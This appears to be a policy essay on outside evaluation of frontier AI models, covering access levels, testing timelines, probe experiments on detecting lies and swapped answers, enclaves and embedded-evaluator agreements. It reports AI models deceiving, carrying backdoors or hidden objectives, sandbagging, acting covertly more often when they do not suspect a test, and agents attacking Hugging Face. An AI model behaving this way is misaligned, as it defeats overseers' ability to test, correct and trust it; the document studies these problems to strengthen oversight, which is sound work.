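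Adan and colleagues' most debatable choice is to treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource. Sunbird's high rating depends on this choice, because the Hewlett Foundation paid for its computing. If they had treated grants like company credits, Sunbird would have looked more like Lelapa AI, a South African company that used free credits from Microsoft and was rated partially independent. SAfriSenti, which had no dedicated funding, would then have been the only project rated highly independent.

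Grants are harder to withdraw than credits, but critics of the safety community's funders worry less about cancelled grants than about funders' power to choose which projects begin and which continue. This way of coding leaves that power out, so a nonprofit whose donors all cared about the same few risks would still count as controlling its own money.

Critics of the technology industry also depend on donors. Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired after she criticised its work on language models, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute to work free of the industry's influence. Biometric Update reported that foundations including Ford and MacArthur gave it $3.7 million, and that Gebru planned to turn to other philanthropists if its research antagonised one of them. This plan offers reasonable protection against losing one donor, but less if the other donors share that donor's priorities.

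## How much access a sound evaluation needs

Anyone planning an evaluation, whether for hiring bias or for help with bioweapons, has to decide how much of the model the tester needs to see. In a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and his co-authors argued that testers need to do more than query a model and observe its outputs. Outside evaluators often had only that black-box access.

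The argument, which Charnock and colleagues restated in 2026 with Casper as a co-author, starts with how little of a model's behaviour testers can cover with prompts alone. There are so many possible inputs that a tester who gets ten thousand harmless answers still can't be sure what the next prompt would produce. Results also depend on how good the tester is at prompting. The method is especially weak against backdoors, hidden triggers that switch a model to different behaviour, because the model looks normal to a tester who never happens on the trigger.

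Deeper access lets a tester do more than prompt the model. Gradients, which measure how small changes would affect the model's output, let the tester search for a harmful response by calculation instead of guessing at prompts. The tester can also alter the model's activations and observe how its behavior changes, or fine-tune it on dangerous material. If a little training is enough to make it perform well, the model probably already had the knowledge but had been refusing to provide it.

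Casper and his co-authors also proposed two ways for companies worried about theft to give evaluators deeper access without letting the model's weights leave the company. A company can run the evaluator's tools on its own servers and send back only the results, or it can invite the evaluator to work on site. These arrangements don't resolve which tests need deeper access, or whether more time or more data could substitute for it.

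### The Access Levels

Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels (ALs) for tests of dangerous capabilities. The levels spell out what "appropriate" access might mean in a European code of practice that does not define the term. An Access Level describes only what the company provides, whereas Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels grade how much an audit can establish.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
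|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries to several checkpoints and to versions without refusals, chains of thought, safety filters that the evaluator can switch off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, word probabilities, the filters' responses | Viewing and changing activations, gradients, fine-tuning by any method, the filters themselves |
| Information | The model's standing instructions, topics in its training data, its safeguards and how well they work, brief statements about the company's own tests | How the company ran its tests, how it set up the model's tools | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, rules on staff access |
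| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| When it might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A big jump in capability | A jump so large that the release decision depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could offer AL2 now, because they had already provided many parts of it at some point. For example, OpenAI had let outsiders fine-tune a model on their own data, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had given the UK and US government institutes several versions of their safety filters. AL3 was more speculative. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

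A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each passing its activations to the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. By the paper's definitions, an evaluator who can read hidden-layer activations but not change them has only grey-box access. Yet the list for AL2 doesn't include reading these activations, so a company could meet AL2 in full without showing them to anyone.

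The paper also argues that a company probably can't make up for restricting one kind of access by granting more of another. For example, a backdoor is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator who has the complete training data. The paper does describe some limited substitutions. Word probabilities, for instance, reduce the random variation in test scores, so an evaluator who has them needs fewer samples and can finish sooner.

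### How long evaluators actually get

The 20 working days also come from the European code, and evaluators have rarely had that long. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking what it found. Some of the clearer cases are these:

| Model | Evaluator | Time for testing |
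|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

None of these reaches 20 working days. GPT-5 comes closest, because METR got its first checkpoint exactly four weeks before the release, but it is unclear whether METR kept access until the end. Many companies don't disclose how long their outside tests last, so the usual period could be longer than the table suggests. On this evidence, a company could give an evaluator everything in the model-access row of AL1 and still not meet AL1, the lowest level, because the evaluator had too little time.

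In a week, an evaluator can run existing benchmarks and try the obvious ways around the safeguards, but has little time to build a new test or find out whether a test failed because of the model or a bug. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second two days later. It expected the experiments it wanted to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. That was probably more useful to readers than a hurried verdict.

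Sometimes the evaluator gets no time to test a model before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to give UK AISI pre-release access to Claude Mythos 5.1. According to the *Financial Times*, which Ticong cites, the decision caused concern inside the institute.

Longer tests can delay a launch, and they can also miss late changes to the model. Companies keep changing a model in the last weeks before release, so the version an evaluator spends a month testing may be quite different from the one customers get. This is a reason to let evaluators keep testing new checkpoints as they appear, but a weak reason to give them less time.

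### What can stand in for access

Goyal and colleagues designed their simulated audits to measure how far an auditor can trade access, data and computing power for one another.

The auditor in these experiments is a small neural network, which the paper calls a probe. The researchers choose a question to which they already know the answer, such as whether a given reply is a lie. They give the probe the information that an auditor with a certain level of access would have, train it on some of the examples and score it on the rest. They repeat this with different mixes of resources, and run each mix 64 times, redrawing the data and varying the probe's random starting point, to see how much the results vary by chance.

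An auditor with the least access sees only the model's output. Greater access adds the probabilities or raw scores behind it, and then the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Data means the number of queries or transcripts the auditor has.

Goyal and colleagues use "computing power" to mean only the size of the probe, which never has more than about 200,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They find that a larger probe helps little in two of their three tasks, but this doesn't show how much computing power an evaluator needs to run the model itself. Running AI agents for hours on hard software tasks, for example, takes far more computing power than a probe of this size.

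**Measuring bias.** In the first task, the auditor estimates how differently a model treats two groups of people. If *f(x)* is the model's prediction for person *x*, the fairness gap is

Δ = | average *f(x)* in group 1 − average *f(x)* in group 0 |

The models were small classifiers that took five numbers as input, one of which marked the person's group. With all but the smallest probes, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10. Letting the auditor see inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined entirely by the model's outputs, and an auditor who estimates it wrongly has usually seen too few of them.

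**Catching a swapped answer.** When an auditor asks how a model responds to one applicant, a dishonest company might send back its response to someone else. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 more small classifiers. To make the swap hard to spot, they chose a substitute who got the opposite answer from the model with about the same confidence.

Access mattered most on this task, which is scored from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. A probe given only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many it was given. Adding the raw number behind the model's answer raised the score by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the one nearest the input a further 0.05, presumably because that layer keeps traces of which applicant the model really processed. After about 100 queries per model, more data hardly helped.

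In a side experiment, the researchers stopped matching the substitutes on confidence, and the raw number alone was then enough to catch nearly every swap. This suggests that catching a careful cheat takes more access than the modest amount that would expose a careless one. A company that controls the interface might also forge the hidden layers to fit the false answer. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing an output, but they did not simulate it.

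**Detecting lies.** The last task used real language models with published weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (sizes in billions of parameters). A user asks whether a simple statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer honestly or to deceive. The probe sees the question and reply but not the instructions. Its score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply.

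Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by an average of 0.13 across the four models, and each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less. A probe given that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for a probe given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. A probe given both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 on average, though its size mattered more with only 100.

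### A level curve, worked through

These averages hide big differences between models, which the paper's level curves help show. *P*(access, data, computing power) is the score an auditor can reach with those resources. A level curve joins all the combinations that give the same *P*, as a contour line on a map joins places at the same height. If the curve runs from "much access, little data" to "little access, much data", the auditor can substitute one for the other.

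The table gives average scores for two of the models, with the largest probe.

| Transcripts | Mistral, text and word probabilities | Mistral, plus one hidden layer | Qwen, text and word probabilities | Qwen, plus one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.691 | 0.849 | 0.701 | 0.983 |
| 180 | 0.753 | 0.884 | 0.742 | 0.987 |
| 3,000 | 0.883 | 0.961 | 0.884 | 0.996 |

An auditor of Mistral who needs a score of 0.88 can reach it with 180 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. If the company refuses to show the layer, the auditor can reach practically the same score with word probabilities and 3,000 transcripts, about seventeen times as much data.

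An auditor of Qwen cannot make up for missing hidden-layer access with more transcripts. With one hidden layer, 100 transcripts give a score of 0.983, while 3,000 transcripts without it give only 0.884. No tested number of transcripts reaches 0.98 without hidden layers. A regulator who used Mistral to work out how many extra transcripts can replace hidden-layer access, then applied that figure to Qwen, would require far too little of the company.

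Goyal and colleagues conclude that resources can replace one another, while Charnock and colleagues say that different kinds of access generally can't. They are partly talking about different things, since Charnock and colleagues compare model access with documents and time, and Goyal and colleagues compare it with queries and probe size. But the experiments are consistent with both conclusions. Queries replaced access when the auditor was measuring bias, but no number of queries was enough when the auditor saw only the yes-or-no answers of a company that was cheating.

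### How far to trust simulated audits

Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers trained on artificial data. The third used language models, which are much more realistic, but tested them on only one kind of question from an existing dataset. The method also requires a researcher to have every level of access and all the correct answers, so outsiders can't draw these curves for a closed model unless its owner helps. They would have to draw them for open models and assume the closed one is similar, which the contrast between Mistral and Qwen gives reason to doubt.

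A more serious weakness in the results for lies is that the probes worked less well on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. Goyal and colleagues trained them on models instructed to deceive, then tested them on other lies, such as a model falsely denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question after the user announces a harmful purpose. With the most data and the deepest access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. When the lie was choosing a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, and access to hidden layers gave slightly lower scores than access to word probabilities alone.

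The probes may have learned to recognise when a model is following an order to deceive, rather than when it is lying. An auditor worried about a deceptive model has no labelled collection of that model's real lies to train on, so 0.67 is the most relevant figure for that auditor.

Still, the experiments help anyone negotiating for access to a language model. Most of the gain in lie detection came from reading a single hidden layer. AL2 does not include that access, but requesting it is asking for much less than the weights.

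### Searching for a hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, describes an "auditing game" in which teams with different access investigated a model that had a hidden objective. This is a more open-ended problem than building a lie detector, which looks for something defined in advance. According to Goyal and colleagues, one team uncovered the objective using access to the weights and training data, while the team limited to an API did not.

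This exercise is closer to an evaluator's real job than any of the probe experiments, and it favours deeper access, but it doesn't settle which kind. The successful team had both the weights and the training data, and if the clue was in the data, a company could have supplied that without sharing the weights. The organisers had also planted a hidden objective for the teams to find, whereas an evaluator of a commercial model doesn't know whether one exists and has to decide when to stop looking.

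In December 2025, UK AISI published an auditing game of its own that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

### When the model suspects a test

Giving evaluators more prompts and more time does little to solve evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, it will behave better on the extra prompts too.

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with AVERI, measures how much a model's speculation that it is being tested can affect its behavior. Working with OpenAI, Apollo edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model and counted how often it then acted covertly. When Apollo removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, the rate of covert action rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When Apollo inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator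 with ordinary black-box access could not have run this experiment, because it requires rewriting the model's reasoning midway.

A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic examined the activations of its Claude Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned being tested in 0.8%. Another Anthropic method, which turns activations into readable text, showed signs of awareness 16% of the time when the model had said nothing. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common in both models.

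Apollo Research concludes from this that if a company's own testers used a certain kind of access, outside evaluators should get something equivalent, unless the company can show that they don't need it. The rule covers versions of the model that the company has made less aware of being tested. Apollo would benefit from such a rule because its business is testing models, but the rule is hard to fault, since a company that had to look inside its model before trusting its own results can't easily argue that outsiders need only the outputs.

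Evaluators who can't see activations have mostly relied on the chain of thought, which is becoming a weaker substitute. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, which leaves evaluators almost no cases where it didn't suspect a test to compare with the rest. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

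All this makes a strong case that evaluators of the most capable models need to see inside them, but a weaker one that seeing inside will be enough. UK AISI thinks that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. The probes that failed on unfamiliar lies had plenty of access to hidden layers. Suppressing a model's awareness of the test also alters the model, so some of what evaluators then observe may be a side effect.

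### How a secure enclave works

The main objection to deeper access is that weights are valuable and easy to copy. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a company may want to keep them even from some of its own staff. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees the questions may train its next model on them, even by accident. In an ordinary test, either the evaluator has to send the questions to the company's servers or the company has to hand over the weights.

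A secure enclave might spare them the choice. It is a protected area of a computer in which the chip encrypts all the data in memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a company and an evaluator can use one:

1. The manufacturer builds unique secret numbers into each chip. It also publishes certificates with which anyone can check that a digital signature came from a genuine chip.
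2. The company or the evaluator rents a machine with such a chip from a cloud provider and starts the enclave. Whoever rents it can switch it off, but gets no other privilege.
3. As the enclave loads its software, it computes a fingerprint of each layer, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the fingerprints.
4. Both sides compare the fingerprints with those of software they have agreed to trust. If the source code is public, either side can rebuild the software and check that it gets the same result.
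5. The company sends in the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends in the questions and the code that scores the answers. Everything travels in encrypted form.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side the two have agreed on. Then it shuts down and erases the rest.

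Reviewing the code is difficult because the code may itself contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues' solution is to let each side black out parts of its code. Software in the enclave then confirms that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list. These are basic operations, such as adding two sets of numbers, and none of them can send data out. The reviewer therefore knows that the hidden code can't send data to its owner, even without learning what the code does.

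### What each side still has to trust

With an enclave, the two sides still need trust, but mostly in the makers of the equipment rather than in each other. Both have to believe that the chip's manufacturer has kept its keys secret and won't collude with the cloud provider to break the protection. Some of the chip's most basic software is closed, so only the manufacturer can inspect it. A flaw in any other layer could also let data escape, even if both sides checked the fingerprints carefully.

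Encryption doesn't ensure that the evaluator is testing the model customers use. The fingerprints show which software ran, but the company chose which weights to upload. Unless the company also commits to a fingerprint of the weights it gives to customers, even a flawless test may have been run on different ones.

### What the pilots have shown

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried the idea with Anthropic and UK AISI. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset for the institute's private questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing the computation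 and agreeing to it. The participants could also see the model's full design, which no company would accept for a private model.

A 2026 pilot used real secrets. On August 27, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. AVERI used questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that MLCommons had held in reserve from its safety benchmark, AILuminate. No model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety institute used private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither tester could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. The technical report gives no scores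 for Gemini because the pilot was a trial of the method.

Trask and colleagues disclose gaps in the protection. Gemini depends on some of Google's proprietary code, and rewriting it with approved functions would have taken too much engineering. As a result, AVERI could not inspect all the code or have the enclave check all of it against the list, and it went ahead knowing this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint.

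A larger problem is that Google supplied the cloud as well as the model, and Google's own service signed and verified the fingerprints. An enclave is meant to keep the cloud provider out, but here the cloud provider was also the company from which AVERI wanted to hide its questions. Google would still have found the questions much harder to read than with an ordinary API, and there is no sign that it tried. A pilot on another company's cloud, with an independent body checking the fingerprints, would be far more convincing.

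Neither pilot gave the evaluator deeper access to the model than an API would. The testers sent in questions and got answers, but the questions stayed secret. An enclave could in principle also let an evaluator read activations or fine-tune a model without ever holding the weights. That would answer most of the security objection to AL3, and it is the experiment most worth running next.

Model size is another obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a machine with a single graphics processor, but the largest models need many working together, and the timing of the messages between them could reveal something about a model's design. Encryption slows the computation by less than 5%, and Trask and colleagues now see the legal agreements and the code review as the main bottleneck. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and expects the results to inform voluntary standards, so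 each new pair of organisations might not have to negotiate the whole arrangement from scratch.

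## What access agreements let evaluators see and publish

Before starting work, an embedded evaluator normally signs an agreement that sets which models and records they may examine, which employees they may talk to, and what the company may remove from their report. Anthropic signed one with METR in October 2026, and OpenAI signed four in November. Both companies had promised employee-like access in September. Anthropic's agreement comes fairly close to that on paper, but OpenAI's do not. By early December, one of OpenAI's evaluators was complaining publicly.

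### The five agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets common rules for its four evaluators. The evaluators publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Other rules cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The table compares these agreements with the one Anthropic described in *An update on independent evaluators*.

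| Agreement | People and duration | What they assess | Systems and staff open to them | Publication and disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six METR staff, ongoing | Risks at the company | Employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six Apollo staff, four months | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and employees approved in advance | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Apollo can explain their effect |
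| OpenAI and Goodfire | A team that studies model internals | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire publishes some |
| OpenAI and METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in one large training run, then OpenAI's monitors | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's common rules |
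| OpenAI and Transluce | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, old transcripts and safety documents | No results on internal-only models. Disputes can go to a board committee, and Transluce can report refused requests |

METR and Apollo each have six people inside a company, but Apollo's have to leave after four months. Transluce's six weeks include Christmas and the New Year. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

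METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. According to the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR would set its own priorities within the run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors had missed. The largest run is a sensible place to start, but the assessment won't show whether a smaller run went wrong. There was only preliminary agreement on the second assessment, of the monitors.

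Goodfire's arrangement differs from the others because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. This work is useful, but it is closer to consulting than to checking the company on the public's behalf. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

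### What OpenAI can keep out of a report

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of the pilot's terms. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report before release and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". That category is very wide, since almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is useful, but a company that wanted to hide a finding could still often object to a confidential detail in the same passage.

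If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it first goes to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go to the committee directly. The committee will get the unredacted findings whatever happens to the public version, so OpenAI's managers can't hide a bad result from the board by calling it confidential. The public has to trust the committee to act on those findings.

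A more serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one. Apollo and others argued for embedding partly because some of the worst risks may arise before a company releases anything, and Transluce may have to leave results from that stage out of its report. The announcement doesn't say whether Transluce could publish them if OpenAI later released the model. Allowing this would be a small concession for OpenAI, since customers would already be using the model.

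Apollo's agreement with OpenAI doesn't let it publish what its evaluators learn in conversation unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor had stopped working for a month, Apollo can check the monitor's records or ask OpenAI to attest to the failure. If the records don't settle the matter and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

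Such a rule is reasonable because employees misremember things, and an engineer on one team may not know that another team had a second monitor running. But the rule is most restrictive for problems that nobody wrote down, and those are the ones evaluators most need employees to tell them about.

NPR reported that Apollo must also tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who gets in touch but isn't on the approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That helps evaluators who know whom to ask for, but is much less useful to a worried employee who wants to raise something without the company knowing. In its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle on the risk report. It is harder to get an honest answer to that question if the company hears about each new conversation first.

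In its principles for outside assessors, which Constantin reported in September, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Security researchers often accept this for software flaws, because publishing early could help an attacker. The same reason applies to a hole in a model's safeguards, but it applies poorly to a finding such as training having rewarded deception, which outsiders can't exploit and the company may not be able to fix quickly. A short delay for safeguard flaws, and none for findings outsiders can't exploit unless the evaluator agrees, would protect users just as well.

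In return, Transluce got the right to publish a record of its access requests. It can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. Apollo Research has a similar right, which it calls "meta-transparency" and treats as essential to the pilot. A public list of refusals would reveal no company secrets, and it would let readers compare OpenAI with Anthropic or Google. If a new evaluator could copy only one clause from these agreements, this would be a good choice.

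These terms are mostly better than what evaluators had before. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered February and March 2026, METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. Anthropic once held a veto over an entire METR review, but has since given up that power over reports by METR's embedded team.

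### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The clearest test so far of what readers get from such access is METR's assessment, published in early November 2026, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup matters because a company whose AI does most of the work of building the next AI might advance faster than anyone can check it. NPR described the report as being about Anthropic using AI to "significantly speed up model development", and wrote that it had raised concern about how close the leading companies were to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more powerful AI on its own. Some people in the field called for new regulation.

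METR shared its top-level conclusions but said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of the withheld evidence.

Even when an agreement promises narrow redactions, a short redaction can remove the evidence an argument depends on. For example, an evaluator's argument might rest on one chart of how long research projects took before and after a new model arrived. Redacting that chart would remove a small part of a long report but most of the reader's reason to believe the argument. Any limit on redactions should therefore account for how much of the argument they remove, as well as how much of the text.

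Anthropic may well have had good reasons for withholding this material. Evidence of research speed is likely to show what a company is working on, how much computing power it uses and which methods succeed, all of which would be valuable to competitors. In its 2025 review, METR had tried to mark where non-public evidence informed its conclusions. The table of withheld evidence goes further by listing in one place what readers would otherwise have to infer from gaps in the text.

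Readers can still check whether the published evidence favors METR's conclusion and whether METR's reasoning from it is sound. They can use the table to see how much of the case is missing, and a journalist or legislator can ask Anthropic about a particular item instead of objecting to secrecy in general. If Anthropic later publishes some of the missing material, anyone can compare it with METR's conclusion.

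When most of the best evidence is hidden, readers have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty, because nobody outside can check whether it interpreted that evidence correctly. This is a bigger problem for estimates of how much AI speeds up research than for simple factual questions, such as whether a company ran a test it said it had run. Two careful people could look at the same internal records and disagree about how much of a speed-up came from AI and how much from more staff or computers.

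A second evaluator with no ties to METR could help by examining the same evidence and publishing its own conclusion. Anthropic could also release rough ranges instead of exact figures, much as METR suggested for one secret estimate in 2025. Neither step would require Anthropic to show its competitors the original records.

OpenAI disclosed more later the same month, when it published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. METR used the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Mowshowitz called the release "an excellent sign". The data describe the models and not the research behind them, so they can't replace an assessment like the one at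 Anthropic, but anyone can use them to check METR's calculation.

The November assessment still has value because Anthropic let an outsider publish an uncomfortable conclusion about the company, and people acted on it. OpenAI could have blocked such a conclusion under its terms for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

When three outside researchers investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, they had six days to answer seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

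The last of these limits probably hindered them the most. Records can show what a model did and perhaps what it wrote while doing it. To find out why it acted that way, an investigator would want to put the same model in a similar situation, with harmless copies in place of the real targets, and change one thing at a time. For example, they could test whether the model still attacks when the instructions forbid it, or stops when the task is easier. The results would show whether the attack was a freak accident or a pattern that will recur. An investigator who can't run the model has to guess from a single episode.

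OpenAI had an obvious reason to be cautious with a model that had just attacked another company. But that reason better justifies running the model on isolated machines, or having OpenAI's staff run tests that the investigators designed, than allowing no queries at all.

Agreeing on questions in advance tells both sides which records to prepare, which helps when they have only six days. But an investigation often turns up something nobody thought to ask about, so investigators need the right to pursue new questions, or at least to tell the public that they couldn't. In July, METR had published its own outline of the questions that a thorough outside investigation of such behaviour should answer and the access it might need.

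Even so, the people who handled the investigation inside OpenAI were proud of it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three former OpenAI safety researchers, write in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the investigation "was without precedent" and that OpenAI was writing its internal policies as the work went on. They say the investigation and OpenAI's other work with outside auditors that summer alerted the world to the state of frontier AI. METR's November agreement would also fill the largest gap, because it includes putting questions to the model at different stages of the training run under study (sampling checkpoints).

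### The three dismissed researchers

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote that letter because the company had dismissed them in October 2026, a few weeks after Altman's pledge. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

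They were accused of sharing confidential information with METR. A company has to be able to enforce confidentiality, and evaluators depend on it too, because no company will open its records to outsiders if its own staff share whatever they like. If an employee did break a clear rule, working on safety would not excuse it.

All three deny wrongdoing. According to the letter, Korbak made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time, and the investigation required close contact with outsiders to build trust. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he discussed this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

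Wang's explanation, which doesn't involve evaluators, is that she had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked for the access to end once she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to remove it. The executive's messages appeared mixed in with hers, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes. The letter also denies that any of the three leaked material for an article in The Information about AI designs that would be harder to monitor, which they say undermined their own work.

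This account comes from people defending their own conduct, so it can't settle whether any of them broke a rule. But one of their points is persuasive either way. If OpenAI was still writing its policies for outside investigators during the investigation, other employees could reasonably be unsure what they were allowed to tell METR. Employees who are unsure, and who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, will tend to tell an embedded evaluator less, even if every dismissal was justified.

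Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI not to use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping METR or narrowing its access, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Their letter was addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, which now hears Transluce's disputes, among others. OpenAI later signed with METR, so the worst of their fears did not come true. The November rules on approved contacts also make it clearer how staff may deal with Apollo, but they keep that collaboration fairly closed, whereas Korbak wanted clear rules for open collaboration.

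### Altman's pledge and Apollo's complaint

On September 12, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get ongoing, employee-like access. When details of OpenAI's pilot came out two months later, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes. She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees learn a lot from such messages, including about concerns that never made it into a document. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

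OpenAI answered that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for checking important safety claims.

Both parts of that answer may be true, but neither shows that OpenAI kept the pledge. Transluce, which has an incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI, stated that its access "is not comparable" to employee-like access. Apollo had also said the terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). When two of the four evaluators say this about their own agreements, it is hard to argue that outsiders have misunderstood. Mowshowitz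 thought the pilot plausibly met OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, but those commitments are separate from the pledge and weaker.

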